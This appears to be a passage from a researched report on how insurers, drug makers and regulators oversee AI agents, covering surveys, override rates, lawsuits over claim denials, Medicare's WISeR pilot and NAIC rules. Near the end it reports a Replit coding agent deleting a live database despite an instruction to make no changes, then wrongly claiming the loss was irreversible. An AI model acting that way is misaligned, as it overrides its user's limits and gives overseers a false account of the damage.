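Insurers and drug companies do not appear to have published logs like these or override rates for their agents, though some may keep them privately. Figures such as Allianz's five-minute processing time and its share of fully automated pet claims measure speed and automation, not how often a person changed a result.

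Imsirovic's evidence to the NAIC suggests that outsiders see little of this information. AM Best has no official process for gathering data on how insurers govern AI, and he said most of what he knows comes from conversations. When asked whether written procedures were beginning to appear, he said he had not seen much documentation. He argued that an insurer should be able to show an example of a person who challenged a result, changed it or stopped the process. That is a reasonable minimum, but an insurer could produce one such example even if its handlers approved almost everything else unread.

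### From code to claims

Code is unusually easy to oversee because developers can run it, test it and compare versions before release, and can often restore the old version if the new one fails. Anthropic points out that checking an agent's output in law, medicine or finance may take much more effort than checking code, and may sometimes require as much expertise as doing the work.

Faulty code also tends to become apparent quickly. In the study by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, half of the fixes made within 30 days came in the first week. But a wrongly refused claim may never be discovered if the customer accepts the refusal, and a customer who is overpaid has little reason to report it. If an agent misreads an entry criterion and excludes a patient from a trial, the patient may not know that they were eligible. If the agent leaves a hospital off a shortlist, there are no enrolment figures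 to show that it would have been a good choice. Insurers and trial sponsors therefore have to look for errors that software teams could often wait to discover.

Some errors are hard to undo. An insurer can reopen a refused claim for roof damage, but by then the family may have borrowed money for the repair or lived with the leak. A patient wrongly kept out of a clinical trial cannot join once enrolment has closed.

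The rise in approvals could well occur in claims handling too. Small claims resemble each other more than code changes do, so approval might become routine even sooner, although nobody has published logs that would test this. Letting an agent run and interrupting it when necessary is less suited to claims, because it depends on having time to stop or reverse a mistake. It works for an agent that is gathering documents or drafting a file note, but not for one that sends refusals or pays large claims. Anthropic, which sells agents, argues against rules that require people to approve every action, on the grounds that they would cause friction without necessarily making anyone safer. That argument is persuasive for the many steps that a handler can easily reverse, but much less so for the few irreversible ones.

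## What firms and supervisors say about current use

Insurers and medicines companies do not publish logs of their agents' activity, so outsiders rely mainly on what firms tell supervisors, rating agencies, investors and the press. These accounts vary enormously on how many firms use agents, but are much more consistent on what the agents do, which is mostly to assist people.

### How many firms have agents

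The newest official figures come from two British regulators, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). They published their fourth survey of the subject, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), on 26 October. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 banks, insurers, investment firms and other companies responded, and 105 of them completed the full version, which had detailed questions about agents. Of those 105, 80% had deployed agents and another 14% planned to do so within a year. Firms could report several kinds:

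| What the agents do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Support people's decisions | 80% |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Act with conditional autonomy, needing human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with limited human involvement at the time | 2% |

The 2% figure represents about two of the 105 firms. The most common agents were for office productivity and coding. Only 16% of firms used agents for automated communication with customers, and no more than 9% let agents execute trades, start payments or approve customer outcomes, or planned to in the coming year. For an insurer, approving a customer outcome would presumably include deciding a claim. The survey covers all kinds of financial firm, so the shares among insurers alone could be quite different.

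A survey of the insurance industry by Sapiens, which sells software to insurers, found much lower adoption. 87% of respondents prioritised agentic AI but only 16% had adopted it, according to Beinsure's *Sapiens Insurance AI Maturity Index* (2026). British banks may well be ahead of insurers, but the gap between 16% and 80% probably also reflects what people counted as an agent. Forrester, a research firm that sells advice on technology, observes in *Agentic AI In Insurance* that people use "agentic" for everything from summarising assistants to fully autonomous systems. An insurer whose programmers use a coding agent, but which has no agents in claims, could count as an adopter in one survey and not in another. Sapiens also reports that 67% of respondents expect autonomous AI within three years, a forecast it would profit from if insurers believed it.

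### Older surveys with wider definitions

Most official surveys of insurers asked about AI in general, which includes pricing models and fraud scores that long predate agents. The NAIC surveyed US insurers one line of business at a time. Hilton (2023) reported the results for car insurers in *NAIC survey*, and InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC* covered home insurers. Hilton's *58% of life insurers use artificial intelligence or are interested* (2023) covered life insurers, and a report by the NAIC (2025) covered health insurers.

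The European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) asked only about generative AI. It published the results in its *Generative AI Market Survey* (2026), and DLA Piper's *EIOPA survey on GenAI and insurance* (2026) gives more figures. The previous British survey was the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024).

| Who answered | When | What the figure includes | Share |
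|---|---|---|---|
| US car insurers | Reported March 2023 | Using AI or machine learning, planning to, or planning to explore it | 88% |
| US home insurers | Reported August 2023 | Using AI or interested in it | 70% |
| US life insurers | Reported December 2023 | Using AI or interested in it | 58% |
| 93 US health insurers | Reported 2025 | Using AI or machine learning | 84% |
| 347 European insurers | Asked May to July 2025 | Using generative AI | 65% |
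| UK financial firms | Reported 2024 | Using AI | 75% |
| 196 UK financial firms | Reported October 2026 | Using AI | 86% |

The first three figures include companies that were only interested in AI, so they are not adoption rates. Kevin Gaffney, then Vermont's insurance commissioner, said that one aim of the surveys was to learn about planned practices as well as current ones. The 84% for health insurers is an adoption rate, so the table does not show that car insurers use more AI than health insurers do.

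Most of the 65% in the European figure were still at the proof-of-concept stage, testing whether an idea works. About 64% of the uses were internal, such as analysing documents or helping programmers, and 36% involved customers. EIOPA (2025) sent the questionnaire through national supervisors but let any insurer complete it, so companies keen on generative AI may have been more likely to answer. The answers are also well over a year old.

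The British regulators warn against comparing their surveys directly because the respondents and questions changed, but the mix of systems has shifted substantially. Foundation models (large general-purpose models, including those behind most chatbots) made up 17% of reported uses in 2024, and generative AI made up 56% of reported systems in 2026. In the 2024 survey, 55% of uses already involved some automated decision-making, so the question of who should check automated systems predates AI agents.

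### What insurers tell a rating agency

In August 2026, Imsirovic told state insurance regulators at the NAIC that agents were less widespread in insurance than generative AI, partly because insurers worry about operational and regulatory trouble. Most of the agents he saw had lower-stakes roles, such as answering frequently asked questions or helping with research. Companies typically tell him that they either do not use AI for underwriting or monitor it when they do. Underwriters who use AI usually have it turn unstructured documents into structured data. In claims, it writes summaries for adjusters.

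This is one analyst's impression, with no count of companies. AM Best rates insurers, so they have a reason to sound careful when speaking to its analysts. But Imsirovic was not selling AI, and he also criticised the industry. He said too many companies add AI tools without redesigning the work around them. In his account, a pilot succeeds and more people start using the tool, but the company realises only later that it hasn't adapted the surrounding process.

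If that is common, the term "early pilot" is less reassuring than it sounds. A pilot in which 20 adjusters use AI summaries on real claims already affects customers, and it may have fewer safeguards than a formally launched system.

### Announcements of live agents

Suppliers describe a more advanced industry. O'Hanlon's *Cytora CEO says Zurich proves agentic AI is beyond pilots* (2026) reports a June 2026 claim by Richard Hartley, chief executive of the software company Cytora, that the deployment of its software at the insurer Zurich proves agentic AI has moved beyond experimentation. Cytora wants other insurers to buy its product. One live deployment can show that an insurer was willing to go ahead, but it is weak evidence about the rest of the market.

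techUK, a trade body for British technology companies, describes the examples in *Agents of Change* (2026) as production systems and "not pilots". They include AI that helps insurers price supply-chain risk. This description could be accurate without contradicting Imsirovic, because techUK chose which deployments to document, whereas he was describing what he usually sees.

Insurers also make announcements with an audience in mind. According to Hemenway (2026), in *Allstate’s AI Ecosystem to Include a Personal Agentic Assistant for Customers*, Allstate's chief executive, Tom Wilson, told investment analysts that the company would offer customers a personal agentic assistant early in 2027. Allstate has been developing the assistant for more than a year and is still testing the algorithms. Ask Allstate, an agent the company has already launched, handles customer inquiries, which fits Imsirovic's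 description of lower-stakes work.

Wilson expects some customers to let a machine handle their transactions, and Allstate intends its planned assistant to work with other companies' assistants too. If a customer's assistant arranged cover with an insurer's system, the customer might be the only person able to notice that the policy excluded flood damage. Surveys of insurers would not cover this kind of oversight.

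Allianz's food-spoilage agents are a clearer case of live use in claims, though they handle only small losses and a professional decides each payment. Forrester likewise reports that most live agents in insurance assist existing workflows, and that the early successes are in claims intake, customer service and the sorting of underwriting applications. It gives no figures to support this, and in the same post it advertises a tool for choosing agent projects. But its advice that insurers stop chasing autonomy runs against the suppliers' sales pitch.

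Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) found that customer support was the most common customer-facing use of AI, at 74%, and that firms mainly used AI to improve existing work, not to change their business models. The 74% includes any AI that helps with support, so it is compatible with the British figure of 16%, which covers only agents used for automated customer communications.

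### Automating tasks but not decisions

Claims managers seem to want a similar limit. Davis (2026) attributes this preference to them in the title, *Why claims leaders want AI to automate tasks, not decisions*, but the article features one claims specialist, Clayton Matthews, and one person's view can't establish what the profession thinks. Automating tasks but not decisions is a sensible rule of thumb. For example, an agent that extracts the date of a loss from a form saves time, and an adjuster can easily check the date.

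Tasks are harder to separate from decisions in practice. If an agent misreads 3 March as 3 May on a claim form and the policy ended in April, the error in effect decides the claim unless somebody checks the form. The American Council of Life Insurers, a trade association, asked US regulators to leave algorithms that do not make autonomous decisions out of a planned tool for examining insurers' AI. The regulators refused because such algorithms still influence people's decisions, according to minutes of a December 2025 meeting in the NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026). The regulators had the better argument, because excluding every system that leaves the final decision to a person would have exempted most of the AI that insurers describe to AM Best.

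### Medicines companies and their regulator

The evidence on drug companies comes more from descriptions of individual systems than from counts. The site-selection agents from IQVIA and AstraZeneca and the drafting software that Takeda tested suggest that drug companies, like insurers, start by using AI for advice and drafting. But each company was describing a product it had built, sold or tested, and three examples cannot show how many companies use agents or how closely they supervise them.

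The FDA has been more open about its own use of AI agents. In December 2025 it made agentic AI available to all its staff. It said the agents could help with tasks including meeting management, premarket product reviews, checks on those reviews, monitoring of products already on sale, inspections and administration. The agency also gave staff two months to build their own agents and show them at an event in January 2026.

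The FDA says, based on internal data, that more than 70% of its staff voluntarily use Elsa, a language-model tool it introduced in May 2025. The figure is for this earlier tool rather than for agents, and it does not show how often each person uses it.

According to Tobacco Reporter's *FDA Deploys Agentic AI to Assist Regulatory Reviews*, a spokesperson called the FDA's agentic tool "exploratory" and said that agents make no regulatory decisions. The article also reports that staff review and validate all AI outputs before they enter any official regulatory action. This promise is stronger than what most insurers say in public, because it covers every output that reaches an official action. It doesn't cover what the agent leaves out, such as a cluster of liver injuries it might miss when searching side-effect reports.

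The FDA's use of agents also matters to companies. A drug company's software could draft a study summary, which an AI agent at the FDA could then condense for an assessor. People at both the company and the FDA would sign off, but they could miss an omission in the first draft unless one of them checked the original study.

### Why self-reports overstate oversight

None of the survey results above gives the share of AI outputs that reviewers changed or rejected. Supervisors more often ask whether a reviewer exists than how often the reviewer overrides the AI. For instance, the NAIC's draft examination questionnaire asks whether there is a human in the loop and how the insurer finds and resolves errors, but it doesn't ask for an override rate.

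A survey that asks insurers only whether a human is in the loop can't show how closely that person reviews decisions. Suppose two insurers each send 1,000 proposed refusals to claims handlers. At the first, handlers reopen the files and reverse 60 refusals. At the second, they approve all 1,000 after about ten seconds each. Both insurers can truthfully report that a human is in the loop. Companies use the term so loosely that a third insurer, which lets refusals go out while someone watches a dashboard, could arguably report the same.

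Firms in the British survey reported having AI policies more often than they reported checking their systems. DIGIT reports that 94% of the 105 firms had company-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring, and similar shares reported periodic reviews of their systems or tests for leaks. Since 80% had deployed agents, at least about 30% must have had agents without reporting ongoing monitoring. Some of those firms may check their agents in ways that the survey's categories missed.

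Reviewers also depend on systems their employers did not build. Outside suppliers provided 53% of the systems that firms classed as highly material, up from 35% in 2024, and 34% of respondents named limited transparency as a constraint on adopting third-party AI. A firm that appoints someone to review such a system may be unable to show them how the system reached its result.

Self-reports can also understate both oversight and the use of agents. An experienced handler who phones a customer because something looks odd is doing useful oversight that no questionnaire would record. Companies may play down their use of agents to avoid attention from regulators, which would make adoption figures too low. But that wouldn't make the oversight figures any more reliable, because nobody outside a firm can examine how it supervises an agent it doesn't mention.

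Asking firms for override rates would help, but supervisors would also need to know the reasons for the overrides. Forrester warns that when insurers exclude frontline staff from designing and testing an agent, some staff override its outputs without checking them. That would raise the override rate without improving decisions. Supervisors could instead ask how many outputs people reviewed in the past three months, how many they changed and why, and how many planted errors they caught in a test. A firm with good execution records could answer the first two questions from its logs. Only a firm that had run such a test could answer the third, so supervisors would also learn how many firms had done so.

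## Court cases and reported failures

Lawsuits, inspections and public-records requests sometimes reveal what surveys miss, such as a staff target that left employees little room to disagree with a prediction. The best-known cases come from US health insurance. They involve tools that predict, score or sort, and none of the tools is known to be an agent that plans its own steps. But a person stood between each tool and the customer, as one often would with an agent, so the cases are useful evidence about human sign-off.

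### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

Medicare, the US federal health insurance programme, covers people who are 65 or older or have disabilities. UnitedHealthcare and other insurers cover many of them through private plans called Medicare Advantage. When a patient on one of these plans leaves hospital for a nursing home or rehabilitation centre, the insurer decides how long to keep paying for the stay.

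nH Predict estimates how many days of this care a patient should need by comparing the patient with about six million others. It comes from naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary. Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke a leg and an ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped, as Potter recounts in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (2026). His family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. Potter is a former Cigna executive who now criticises health insurers.

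Lokken's estate is the lead plaintiff in a proposed class action filed against UnitedHealth in a Minnesota federal court in November 2023. The case could involve thousands of people in 21 states, as Payerchin reported that month in *UnitedHealthcare used AI to deny patients’ health insurance coverage, lawsuit says*. The plaintiffs allege that the company used a flawed tool to cut off care, knowing that very few patients would appeal. UnitedHealth has said that the tool is a guide to the care a patient may need and does not make coverage decisions.

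The dispute is therefore partly about whether staff were free to disagree with the prediction. Potter reports that internal naviHealth documents set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the predicted days, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. For a predicted 20-day stay, that is a margin of less than five hours. If the target applied to an average across patients, staff could extend one patient's stay only by shortening another's. Either way, a case manager who thought the tool was wrong had a strong reason to keep quiet, like the Polish advisers whose managers discouraged overrides.

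The target would also undermine the simplest test of the tool, which is to compare predicted stays with actual ones. If staff end care close to the predicted day, the tool will look accurate even if patients needed longer stays. An insurer that gave claims handlers a quota for agreeing with an agent would have the same problem, because the quota itself would keep the override rate low.

In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims but let those for breach of contract and breach of good faith go ahead, partly because the plan documents said clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. An insurer that promises customers a human decision may therefore have to show in court that a human made it. The same would apply if an AI agent had recommended the decision. By late September 2026, according to Potter, the case had forced UnitedHealth to turn over internal information.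 The insurer Humana, which also used nH Predict, faces a similar class action. The allegations against both companies remain unproven.

### The 90% figure

The plaintiffs say that about 90% of appealed denials were overturned, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Many people online have mistakenly repeated the first number as the tool's error rate. If an insurer denied coverage to 100,000 patients, at those rates 200 would appeal and 180 would win. Those appeals don't show how many of the other 99,800 denials were wrong. Even if every appeal was decided correctly, the true error rate could be anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98%.

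Figures for the whole of Medicare Advantage are more informative. Plans often require prior authorisation, meaning a doctor must get the insurer's approval before giving a treatment. According to Potter, the plans made nearly 50 million such decisions in 2023 and denied 3.2 million requests. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of the denials, and more than 80% of those appeals succeeded, so the plans reversed roughly one denial in ten. Some reversals probably happened because the doctor sent a missing document, which wouldn't make the first decision careless. The figures also include decisions made without AI.

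Appeals seem to have been a real check for the people who used them, because somebody reviewed the file again with a reason to doubt the first decision and often with new evidence. But an insurer can't assume a refusal was right just because nobody appealed it. For very little money compared with the cost of a class action, it could have independent clinicians reassess a random sample of uncontested refusals. If they found 30 wrong in a sample of 300, the error rate would be about 10%, give or take three or four percentage points.

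### Cigna and sign-off in bulk

Cigna's PxDx system compares the procedure on a claim with the diagnoses for which Cigna covers it. If they don't match, the claim goes to a company doctor for denial. The plaintiffs in a federal case in California allege that Cigna's doctors denied these claims in batches. Potter puts the rate of these alleged denials at about one a second, which is too fast for a doctor to open a medical file.

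Cigna has said that PxDx is a simple sorting tool that does not use AI. If so, PxDx is even further from an agent than nH Predict is. Cigna has also said that PxDx applies to common, low-cost tests and procedures, and that the review takes place after treatment, so it does not deny anyone care. These points are relevant to how much harm a wrong denial does, although a patient could still be left with a bill. Cigna's reply doesn't explain what the doctor's signature adds.

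It can be reasonable for a doctor not to read every file. If an insurer has a rule that a certain test is never useful for a certain diagnosis, a doctor could examine the rule carefully once, then check a sample of the claims it rejects. That would probably catch more errors than glancing at thousands of identical denials. But the insurer should then describe the denials as automatic, because a customer who hears that a doctor reviewed the claim will assume that the doctor looked at it. Approvals should also be described as automatic when a reviewer accepts 200 of an agent's recommendations at once by clicking a button.

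Cigna was still fighting the case in September 2026.

### Medicare's WISeR pilot

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs directly, rarely required prior authorisation until January 2026. That month it began a pilot called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model, or WISeR, in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Doctors there must seek approval for 13 services that the government considers prone to fraud or overuse, including spinal injections for back pain. Six contractors, mostly technology companies, review the requests and may use AI. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency in charge, requires a human clinician to review every denial.

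Little is public about the contractors' software. Jeremy Friese, chief executive of the Oklahoma contractor Humata Health, told KFF Health News for *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (2026) that Humata's system immediately approves 88% of requests where the clinical data support approval. The other 12% have to wait, and the figure doesn't measure how carefully anyone examines the requests that Humata refuses.

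Figures from Texas are a rare sign of reviewers changing results. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* reports that about 62% of requests there were approved on first submission, and that the share rose to 84% after physicians at the contractor, Cohere Health, reviewed them. Some of the doctors making the requests may have sent better paperwork in the meantime, so the software was not necessarily wrong about every request that was approved later. If Cohere had treated the first answer as final, it would have refused about 38% of requests instead of 16%.

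#### Who pays the reviewers

The clinicians who review denials work for contractors that earn more when Medicare pays less. Hanson explains in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that each contractor receives a percentage of the savings, based on requests that did not lead to a paid claim. Under two CMS safeguards, a contractor loses its payment for a denial that the patient overturns on appeal, and poor quality scores reduce its pay.

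In WISeR, a Medicare pilot, the financial penalties contractors face for low quality scores and for denials overturned on appeal both look weak. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services and obtained about 1,000 pages of WISeR records, which show that low quality scores cut payments by only 5–10%. If appeals were as common and as successful as in Medicare Advantage, a contractor would lose its payment on roughly one denial in ten. Doctors in the pilot may appeal more often than that, since Medicare has said it allowed for a change in the number of appeals. But a contractor that relied on patients giving up would usually still get paid. Even a clinician with all the medical knowledge the job needs can therefore face pressure to agree with a refusal.

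#### Suspected AI errors

Some doctors told KFF Health News they believed AI had invented or garbled facts in denials. James Webb, a radiologist in Tulsa, documented four times that a patient had no numbness, but the contractor still cited numbness as the reason for refusing the spinal procedure. An Arizona doctor requested a neck injection and received a denial about the middle of the back. Friese said he had not heard of any AI hallucinations. Abe Sutton, who directs the CMS centre that runs the pilot, said the agency appreciated feedback and would use it to help doctors understand the process.

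A tired person could have made either mistake. To find out whether a person or the software made the error, an investigator would need the execution record, showing what the software extracted from the notes and which pages the clinician opened. But if Webb's account is right, the review failed either way, because the notes contradicted the stated reason four times.

About a month before the launch, the Ohio contractor, Innovaccer, warned CMS that its software was unfinished and not fully tested. Innovaccer planned to approve every request automatically until the software was ready. This was a sensible way to avoid wrongly refusing patients, but it would also have removed the check CMS was paying for. Innovaccer's portal then failed to open on time, so some Ohio patients waited anyway.

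#### CMS checks its contractors

CMS noticed much of this quickly. Hanson describes letters that CMS sent to four of the six contractors between January and March. Genzeon, in New Jersey, had 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days, although it was supposed to decide within three. Zyter, in Arizona, had sent no decision letters. CMS questioned whether denials by Virtix Health, in Washington, followed the programme's guidance. EFF found that Virtix had denied more requests than it approved in the first three months.

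Genzeon took responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes. Zyter said its problems were technical and had not affected clinical review. The records contain no written reply from Virtix or Innovaccer.

Oversight partly worked in this case, one level above the individual reviewer. CMS compared what contractors did with what they had agreed to do, and it threatened to withhold payment from Innovaccer. It could count late letters and spot unusual denial rates without reopening any medical files. That method would work for AI agents too, but it cannot identify which of Virtix's denials were wrong. Hanson notes that the letters do not establish that anyone lost necessary care.

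#### What happened to treatment

The first measured results appeared in the medical journal *JAMA* in October 2026. Researchers compared health records from the six states with those from the rest of the country for the two years before the launch and the six months after it. Spinal steroid injections for back pain fell by 15% relative to the trend elsewhere, and use of the other targeted services fell by about 20%, according to the University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use*. Use of services that CMS had planned to include but left out did not fall, which makes it more likely that the pilot caused the drop.

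The effect on injections faded from about 21% in the first quarter to 9% in the second, while the effect on the other services fell only from 21% to 18%. Michael Barnett, a co-author, suggests in Brown University's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026) that doctors may be adapting quickly. If they are just learning to fill in the forms, the pilot could add a lot of work while changing little about who gets care.

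The study can't show whether the missing treatments were wasteful or necessary, and it doesn't separate the effect of AI from that of requiring approval at all. It does capture cases that an override rate would miss, in which patients give up before the clinic sends a request. These cases never appear among the denials, so no reviewer can correct the outcome. Bill Curry, a 65-year-old cattle farmer in Oklahoma, spent ten hours on the road over two trips to get one injection, and he didn't go back when his clinic asked him to come in again to fill out a form.

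WISeR is still running. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that CMS should first have submitted the pilot's launch document to Congress. In July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a repeal. Current government funding expires on 11 December, and opponents could use the next spending bill to stop the pilot.

### A drug maker's unreviewed documents

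The FDA sends a warning letter when it finds serious violations at a company. Its letter *Purolea Cosmetics Lab*, sent to a small Michigan manufacturer on 2 April 2026, includes a section on inappropriate use of AI. Purolea made homeopathic products, including some sold for shingles and genital herpes. The company told inspectors that it had used AI agents to write product specifications, procedures and production records that would comply with FDA rules. The FDA faulted it for not reviewing those documents.

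Purolea had also sold its products without process validation, the evidence that a manufacturing process reliably gives the intended result. When inspectors raised this, the company said it had not known about the requirement because the AI agent never mentioned it. The FDA did not accept that as an excuse. If Purolea resumes production, an authorised person in its quality unit must review and clear anything an AI agent produces for this work. The company has stopped making drugs, but when the FDA wrote, some of its products were still on sale and had not expired.

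NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the letter is the fourth FDA warning letter to mention AI. Asa Waldstein, a consultant, told the outlet's readers that it was the first to explain in detail how companies should use AI in quality work. The earlier letters mostly concerned whether an AI product was itself a medical device, according to Morgan Lewis' *FDA’s Warning Letter Suggests Growing Scrutiny of AI Overreliance* (2026).

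This case supports only limited conclusions about the oversight of AI agents. Inspectors also found insects and filth in the building, and Purolea had not tested its finished products for harmful microbes. The company would have failed its inspection even without AI. A large drug company has specialists who know that the law requires process validation. Although the FDA calls the software "AI agents", its letter describes only writing and advice, so it is unclear whether the software could take actions.

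Overlooking a legal requirement is the part of this case most likely to recur elsewhere. A quality manager could have read every document the AI wrote, found each one accurate, and still missed that there was no validation study, because none of the documents was wrong about it. The same problem arises when information about the hospital's current capacity is lost in a hand-off. A reviewer needs a separate list of what the law requires, drawn up without asking the AI.

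### The FDA's own assistant

In July 2025, CNN reported that current and former FDA employees had seen Elsa, the agency's language-model assistant, cite studies that did not exist or misrepresent real ones. The FDA's head of AI acknowledged that Elsa could hallucinate, like other language models. Marty Makary, the commissioner at the time, said he had not heard those specific concerns and that staff did not have to use the tool.

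Most of the employees spoke anonymously, and nobody published a count of the errors. The report also predates the agents that the FDA introduced that December, so it is weak evidence of how the agency's systems perform now. Making a tool optional helps staff who already distrust it, but not those who believe a convincing summary. An assessor can catch an invented study fairly easily by searching for it, but catching a wrong result attributed to a real study takes longer because the assessor has to read the study.

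### When an agent makes the change itself

In all these cases the harm came from a decision, a delay or a document. Software development is again the best source for a well-documented case of an agent doing damage through its own actions. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. The agent deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than a thousand executives and companies, even though Lemkin had told it to make no further changes without permission.

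The agent then wrote that the deletion could not be undone. Lemkin tried anyway and restored the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the incident unacceptable and said the company would keep test databases separate from live ones.

Nothing stopped the agent from acting against Lemkin's instruction, so it was not an approval gate. An insurer that writes "never pay more than AUD 5,000 without approval" in an agent's instructions is no better protected unless the payment system also blocks the transfer. The agent also gave a mistaken account of the damage, so a claims handler who wants to know whether a payment can be recalled should ask the bank, not the agent. Lemkin was lucky that a copy of the data existed, but an insurer cannot restore money that has left an account from a backup.

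### Which failures become public

A failure usually reaches a court only if it harmed someone who noticed and was able to sue. Lokken's family knew when UnitedHealthcare stopped paying and had the bills as evidence. Customers who overpay and patients who never hear about a clinical trial have no such evidence to take to a lawyer. Small losses rarely justify a lawsuit unless thousands of people can join it.

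What the public learns also depends on who holds the documents. EFF could sue for the WISeR records because Medicare is a government programme. A private insurer with the same backlog would have no similar duty to release its records, so WISeR may look worse than private reviews partly because outsiders can see more of it. Discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over evidence, can force a company to produce internal targets and logs. But courts often let companies keep that material confidential, and many cases settle before anyone outside sees it.

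Successful oversight leaves even less of a public record. If a claims handler reopens a file, finds the right policy and pays the customer, there is no lawsuit or news story. Court cases therefore can't show how often human review fails. The Texas figures come from a contractor, but they are more useful for that purpose because they include the requests that went well.

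## Oversight rules for insurers

Insurance supervisors can demand an insurer's records and examine its files without waiting for a lawsuit or a customer complaint. But they need rules to judge those files by, and lawmakers and regulators wrote most of the current rules before insurers had AI agents. The rules usually require an insurer to supervise its AI, and some reserve certain decisions for a qualified person, but few specify how to prove that the person did the job.

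### The NAIC's model bulletin

American insurers answer mainly to state regulators, who coordinate through the NAIC. In December 2023 the NAIC adopted a Model Bulletin on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems by Insurers, which takes effect in a state only when that state's regulator issues it. Mills (2026), in *NAIC AI Systems Tool Enters 12-State Pilot in 2026*, counts 23 states and Washington, D.C., as having done so by early 2026. This count is approximate at best, since the article gives an outdated start date for the EU's rules on insurers' AI.

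The bulletin reminds insurers that existing laws against unfair trade practices and unfair claims handling apply whether a person or a machine made the decision. It creates no new offence, but it tells insurers to keep a written programme for governing any AI that makes or supports decisions about customers. The programme should cover how they test the AI and how they check their suppliers.

Insurers should match these controls to the risk for consumers, which depends partly on how much people take part in the final decision. This seems sensible, because a good reviewer reduces risk. But the insurer makes the assessment itself, and on paper a reviewer who catches nothing looks the same as one who catches most errors. An insurer could therefore cite an ineffective reviewer as a reason to test its agent less. This fits Green's warning that a nominal overseer makes people accept systems they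 would otherwise question.

### A questionnaire for examiners

The NAIC is developing a questionnaire, the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement, to check these programmes. Twelve states began piloting it in March 2026. Some used it in examinations already planned and others sent it out separately, according to the NAIC minutes. In the draft released at the end of August, the insurer first counts its AI systems in each area, such as underwriting or claims, and reports generative and agentic models separately from older kinds. Regulators can then ask about the insurer's governance, its high-risk models and the data behind them.

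The draft includes questions about whether there is a human in the loop, whether a system that directly affects consumers handles high volumes, and whether the insurer cut staff when it introduced the system. The staffing question may be the most informative. If an insurer halves its claims team but still has a handler approve every refusal, each handler has half as long per file, but the insurer would still give the same answer about the human in the loop.

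Under the draft, insurers would also state each model's inherent risk, meaning the risk before counting any controls. This closes part of the gap in the bulletin. An insurer could not give a low risk rating to an agent that proposes refusals just because a handler signs each one, since that sign-off is a control. The insurer still decides which models to call high-risk, although regulators can ask how it decided.

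Each state may add its own questions, so a regulator could ask for override rates, which the draft leaves out, without waiting for the NAIC. Examiners also want change histories and evidence that a company can audit and explain an outcome, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance*. Imsirovic gave the NAIC's regulators a useful way to test such evidence, which is to ask whether the company adjusted a threshold, limited the model's use or added human review when monitoring found a problem. He called a dashboard weak evidence if it never leads to any change.

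#### What insurers objected to

Hilton reported in *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks* that trade groups criticised the project heavily before the pilot began. The American Council of Life Insurers asked for a "targeted, streamlined, outcome-focused framework" in a letter included in the NAIC's *Combined Comments AI Systems Evaluation Tool 2.0* (2025). Days later, the council argued that regulators should ask only about direct effects on consumers, because indirect ones are hard to define. Jamie Walker of Texas replied that indirect risks can add up, but agreed that a pilot should concentrate on direct ones, according to NAIC minutes (2025). The current draft mostly concentrates on direct risks.

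The American Property Casualty Insurance Association cared most about confidentiality. State law generally protects what an insurer tells examiners, but many states give much less protection to documents in a review of proposed prices. The regulators agreed to remove references to reviews of products and policy forms, and to limit the tool to examinations. That was a reasonable concession, because insurers will answer more candidly in private. But it also means customers will not learn which insurers' reviewers ever overturn a decision, unless the NAIC publishes combined figures as it did for its earlier surveys.

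Mondaq's *What To Do If You Receive A NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool* advises insurers to treat a pilot request as a "de facto early exam-style inquiry" that may influence what regulators examine later. Insurers therefore have reason to word their answers carefully, and lawyers may well write many of them, which is a good reason for examiners to read some claim files too.

The NAIC planned two rounds of public comment in the autumn, followed by a vote on a seventh version of the supplement at its national meeting. The NAIC's *2026 Fall National Meeting Tentative Agenda* (2026) scheduled the meeting for 14–17 November in Dallas. It is unclear whether regulators adopted the supplement there. Adoption would give examiners a common set of questions but would not give insurers new duties, because the August draft describes its exhibits as optional and states that it is not intended to create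 requirements.

California, one of the pilot states, is also running its own survey on insurers' use of AI. Responses are due by 30 December, and the state's insurance department will hold a public workshop on 15 December that covers human oversight, according to Insurance Journal's *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned* (2026). The department will use the survey results to decide whether it needs further safeguards.

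### Denials that only a clinician may make

For health insurance, some states also specify who must make the decision. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, covers health insurers that use AI or other software to judge whether care is medically necessary. The software may not deny, delay or change care based even partly on medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue may do so. They must first consider the requesting doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. The software must not rely solely on data about groups of patients, and the state may inspect it.

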